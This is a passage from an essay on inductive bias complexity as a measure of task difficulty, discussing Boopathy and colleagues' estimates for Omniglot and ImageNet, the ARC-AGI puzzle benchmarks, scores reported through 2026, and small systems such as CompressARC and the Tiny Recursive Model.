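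Their example of limited observation is a pole-balancing task with noisy sensors. The controller may need several readings of the angle and velocity to choose the best push, and each reading adds two dimensions to the input. By their formula, the task requires 4.4 billion bits with one reading and about 3 × 10^17 with two. A designer can return the problem to two dimensions by adding a Kalman filter, a standard method from 1960 that merges noisy readings into one running estimate.

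Adding noise has a similar weakness, because it can raise the score without changing the target. Suppose the mail filter gets ten extra features, each set by a coin toss, while the correct rule stays the same. The number of possible inputs rises from 2^20 to 2^30, so the bias required after 250 messages, measured against all Boolean functions, rises from about 1 million bits to about 1.07 billion. The finite-class bound for conjunctions rises only from 250 messages to 360. Specifying which 10 of the 30 features to ignore takes 25 bits and cancels the whole increase.

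Boopathy and colleagues estimated how much an irrelevant second image adds to a task's inductive bias complexity. Pairing every MNIST digit with an unrelated CIFAR-10 photograph, while the label still depends only on the digit, raises the estimate from 10^16 to at least 3 × 10^42 bits, which is higher than the estimate for ImageNet. Cropping out the photograph brings the MNIST estimate back to 10^16.

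Noise can make a task harder in practice, but the work that Boopathy and colleagues cite on this point is about perturbations that an adversary picks to fool the classifier. These are much harder to handle than random noise.

### Omniglot against ImageNet

The most surprising of Boopathy and colleagues' rankings puts Omniglot, at about 10^145 bits, far above ImageNet, at about 10^41. Models make fewer errors on Omniglot, even though it is the newer benchmark. ImageNet dates from 2009, and the best model in their table, a vision transformer from 2021, still mislabelled slightly more than 10% of the photographs. Omniglot dates from 2015, and by 2023 good models misidentified only about 1% of its characters when choosing among 20, so Boopathy and colleagues set 1% as the target error rate.

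This test is imperfect because choosing among 1,000 classes is harder than choosing among 20, and progress also depends on how many people work on a benchmark. Still, a gap of 104 orders of magnitude should have some visible effect.

Most of the gap probably comes from the assumption that a network can classify the new character by comparing it with each of the 20 examples in turn and choosing the best match. The network then has to learn a function of two images instead of 21. The training set also allows far more practice than its size suggests. Boopathy and colleagues count every way of choosing one image for each of 20 letters as a separate training example, so a single alphabet of 20 letters yields about 10^26 of them. These examples overlap heavily, but each one gives practice at the same kind of comparison.

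They would reply that the measure is about designers. Inductive bias complexity, they write, "corresponds to the effort that a model designer must apply", while sample complexity corresponds to what the training data contribute. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* similarly describes it as the amount of guidance a model needs from its designer. On this view, the quick success on Omniglot shows that designers soon found the right bias, but the task may still have required a lot of it.

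The reply is sound as a defence of the definition, since a network that compares images does rule out nearly all of the functions in the space. But the reply doesn't support the link with effort, because the number of functions an assumption excludes has little to do with how hard the assumption is to think of or write down. Work on image classifiers between AlexNet in 2012 and the vision transformer in 2021 raised the ImageNet score by 1.7 × 10^40 bits. Cropping out a photograph beside a digit takes one line of code and supplies well over a hundred times as many bits.

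### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's generalisation difficulty depends on program length, so it hardly changes when a task includes an irrelevant feature that a short instruction can remove. With his 2019 essay, he published a benchmark called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, such as filling every closed outline with yellow. The solver must make the same change to a new grid, and the usual scoring allows two attempts.

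Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one helps with another only through shared concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet wanted solvers to rely on such basic concepts, which people also have, so that nobody could score high just by building in specialist knowledge.

A puzzle solver needs some bias, because if every function from grids to grids is allowed, the examples carry no information about a new grid. If the answer is a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours, a random function that fits the examples gets it right with probability 10^(−100), which corresponds to 332 bits. That number is the same for every rule, as it was with the lamp. A program for the rule, written in a language with commands for finding and recolouring shapes, could be much shorter than 332 bits.

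ARC-AGI-2 keeps the original format but has more complex puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says the games reward exploring efficiently and setting goals when the objective is unclear. Inductive bias complexity does not cover this, because a player's moves determine which examples it sees. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this part of reinforcement learning.

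### Results by December 2026

In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's table of results. Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% on that benchmark when it came out.

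Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes for GPT-5.6, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also depends on an adapter that carries its reasoning from move to move. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can pass on notes that it chooses to keep. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under that setup, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported 62.7% for the previous Astra model under the same setup.

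These differences are a small test of the claim about partial observation. A player that cannot see the rules must infer them from its past moves, so memory of those moves is a bias that suits such games. Designers can supply much of this bias by changing settings, without retraining the model.

ARC Prize also runs a contest in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24.03% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025. In 2026 the winning score was 91.25%, according to Faisal, and four teams passed 85%. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

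The bias in such systems comes from pretraining and from the design of the agents, as one high-ranking entry shows. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs for the transformation, and another agent revises the proposed answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries short sequences of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system never trains its weights on the test games. It scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards, which Frieder credits to many complementary choices, none of them decisive on its own.

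### Small systems without large-scale pretraining

Other researchers have tried to solve the puzzles with very little training data. The smallest network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters. It trains on one puzzle at a time and searches for the shortest description of that puzzle. In 2025, ARC Prize gave paper awards to CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) improved on the Tiny Recursive Model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

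Case and Danger built AlexNot (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*) as an evolutionary search for short programs, guided by hand-written detectors for basic visual concepts. It uses no neural network and needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
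| Simpler Tiny Recursive Model | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | not given | 13.3% |
| 76-million-parameter model from the 2026 contest | not given | 35.7% |

The last figure comes from Faisal, who says that the model was trained from scratch. The scores are on different sets of puzzles, so small differences between rows mean little, but the drop from the first column to the second is much larger. The same bias is enough to solve nearly half of the original puzzles but fewer than one in ten of the more complex ones.

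Systems "trained from scratch" still get help from their training data or their code. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* adds puzzles from a related collection and altered copies of the training puzzles, and trains for 100,000 passes over the data. Vakde trains on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the puzzles to be solved, and notes that every concept the evaluation needs also occurs in the training set. CompressARC is the clearest example because it fits its parameters afresh for each puzzle, so whatever helps it on all of them must be in its code.

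Differences in training also make architectures hard to compare, because a higher score may reflect a larger training budget rather than a better inductive bias. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) trained the Tiny Recursive Model and VARC, a network based on image models, with five amounts of pretraining and four amounts of further training on each test puzzle's examples. More of this further training raised both networks' scores in every setting. VARC remained competitive without pretraining, while the Tiny Recursive Model benefited much more from pretraining.

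### What fast progress can show

A system that solves a task must have the bias the task requires, but its success doesn't show how much bias that is. Measured against all functions from grids to grids, a puzzle with a 10-by-10 answer still requires 332 bits, as it did in 2019, but pretraining now supplies nearly all of them, whether one counts them as data or as bias.

For the largest models, nobody has worked out how much of that supply was specific to ARC. Hidden test sets prevent a model from memorising answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles. The 2025 contest winner relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* links the performance of AI systems to how well their knowledge covers the task. Under Chollet's formula for intelligence, the same score counts for less if it took more practice. The speed of progress also reflects how many people were trying. Faisal reports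 that 8,466 teams sent 98,208 entries to the two contests in 2026.

The small systems are more informative because readers can inspect what their designers contributed. CompressARC shows that the bias needed for at least a fifth of the puzzles it was tested on fits into one short training program, with no other puzzles to learn from. The length of that program is an upper limit on the bias those puzzles require. A large pretrained model's score cannot provide such a limit, even at 100%.

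Failure is just as ambiguous. A network that cannot predict the lamp may lack only 21 bits, and 26 examples contain them, but gradient descent has no efficient way to extract them. An agent that writes programs, as Frieder's agents do, could extract them with Gaussian elimination if it recognised the problem.
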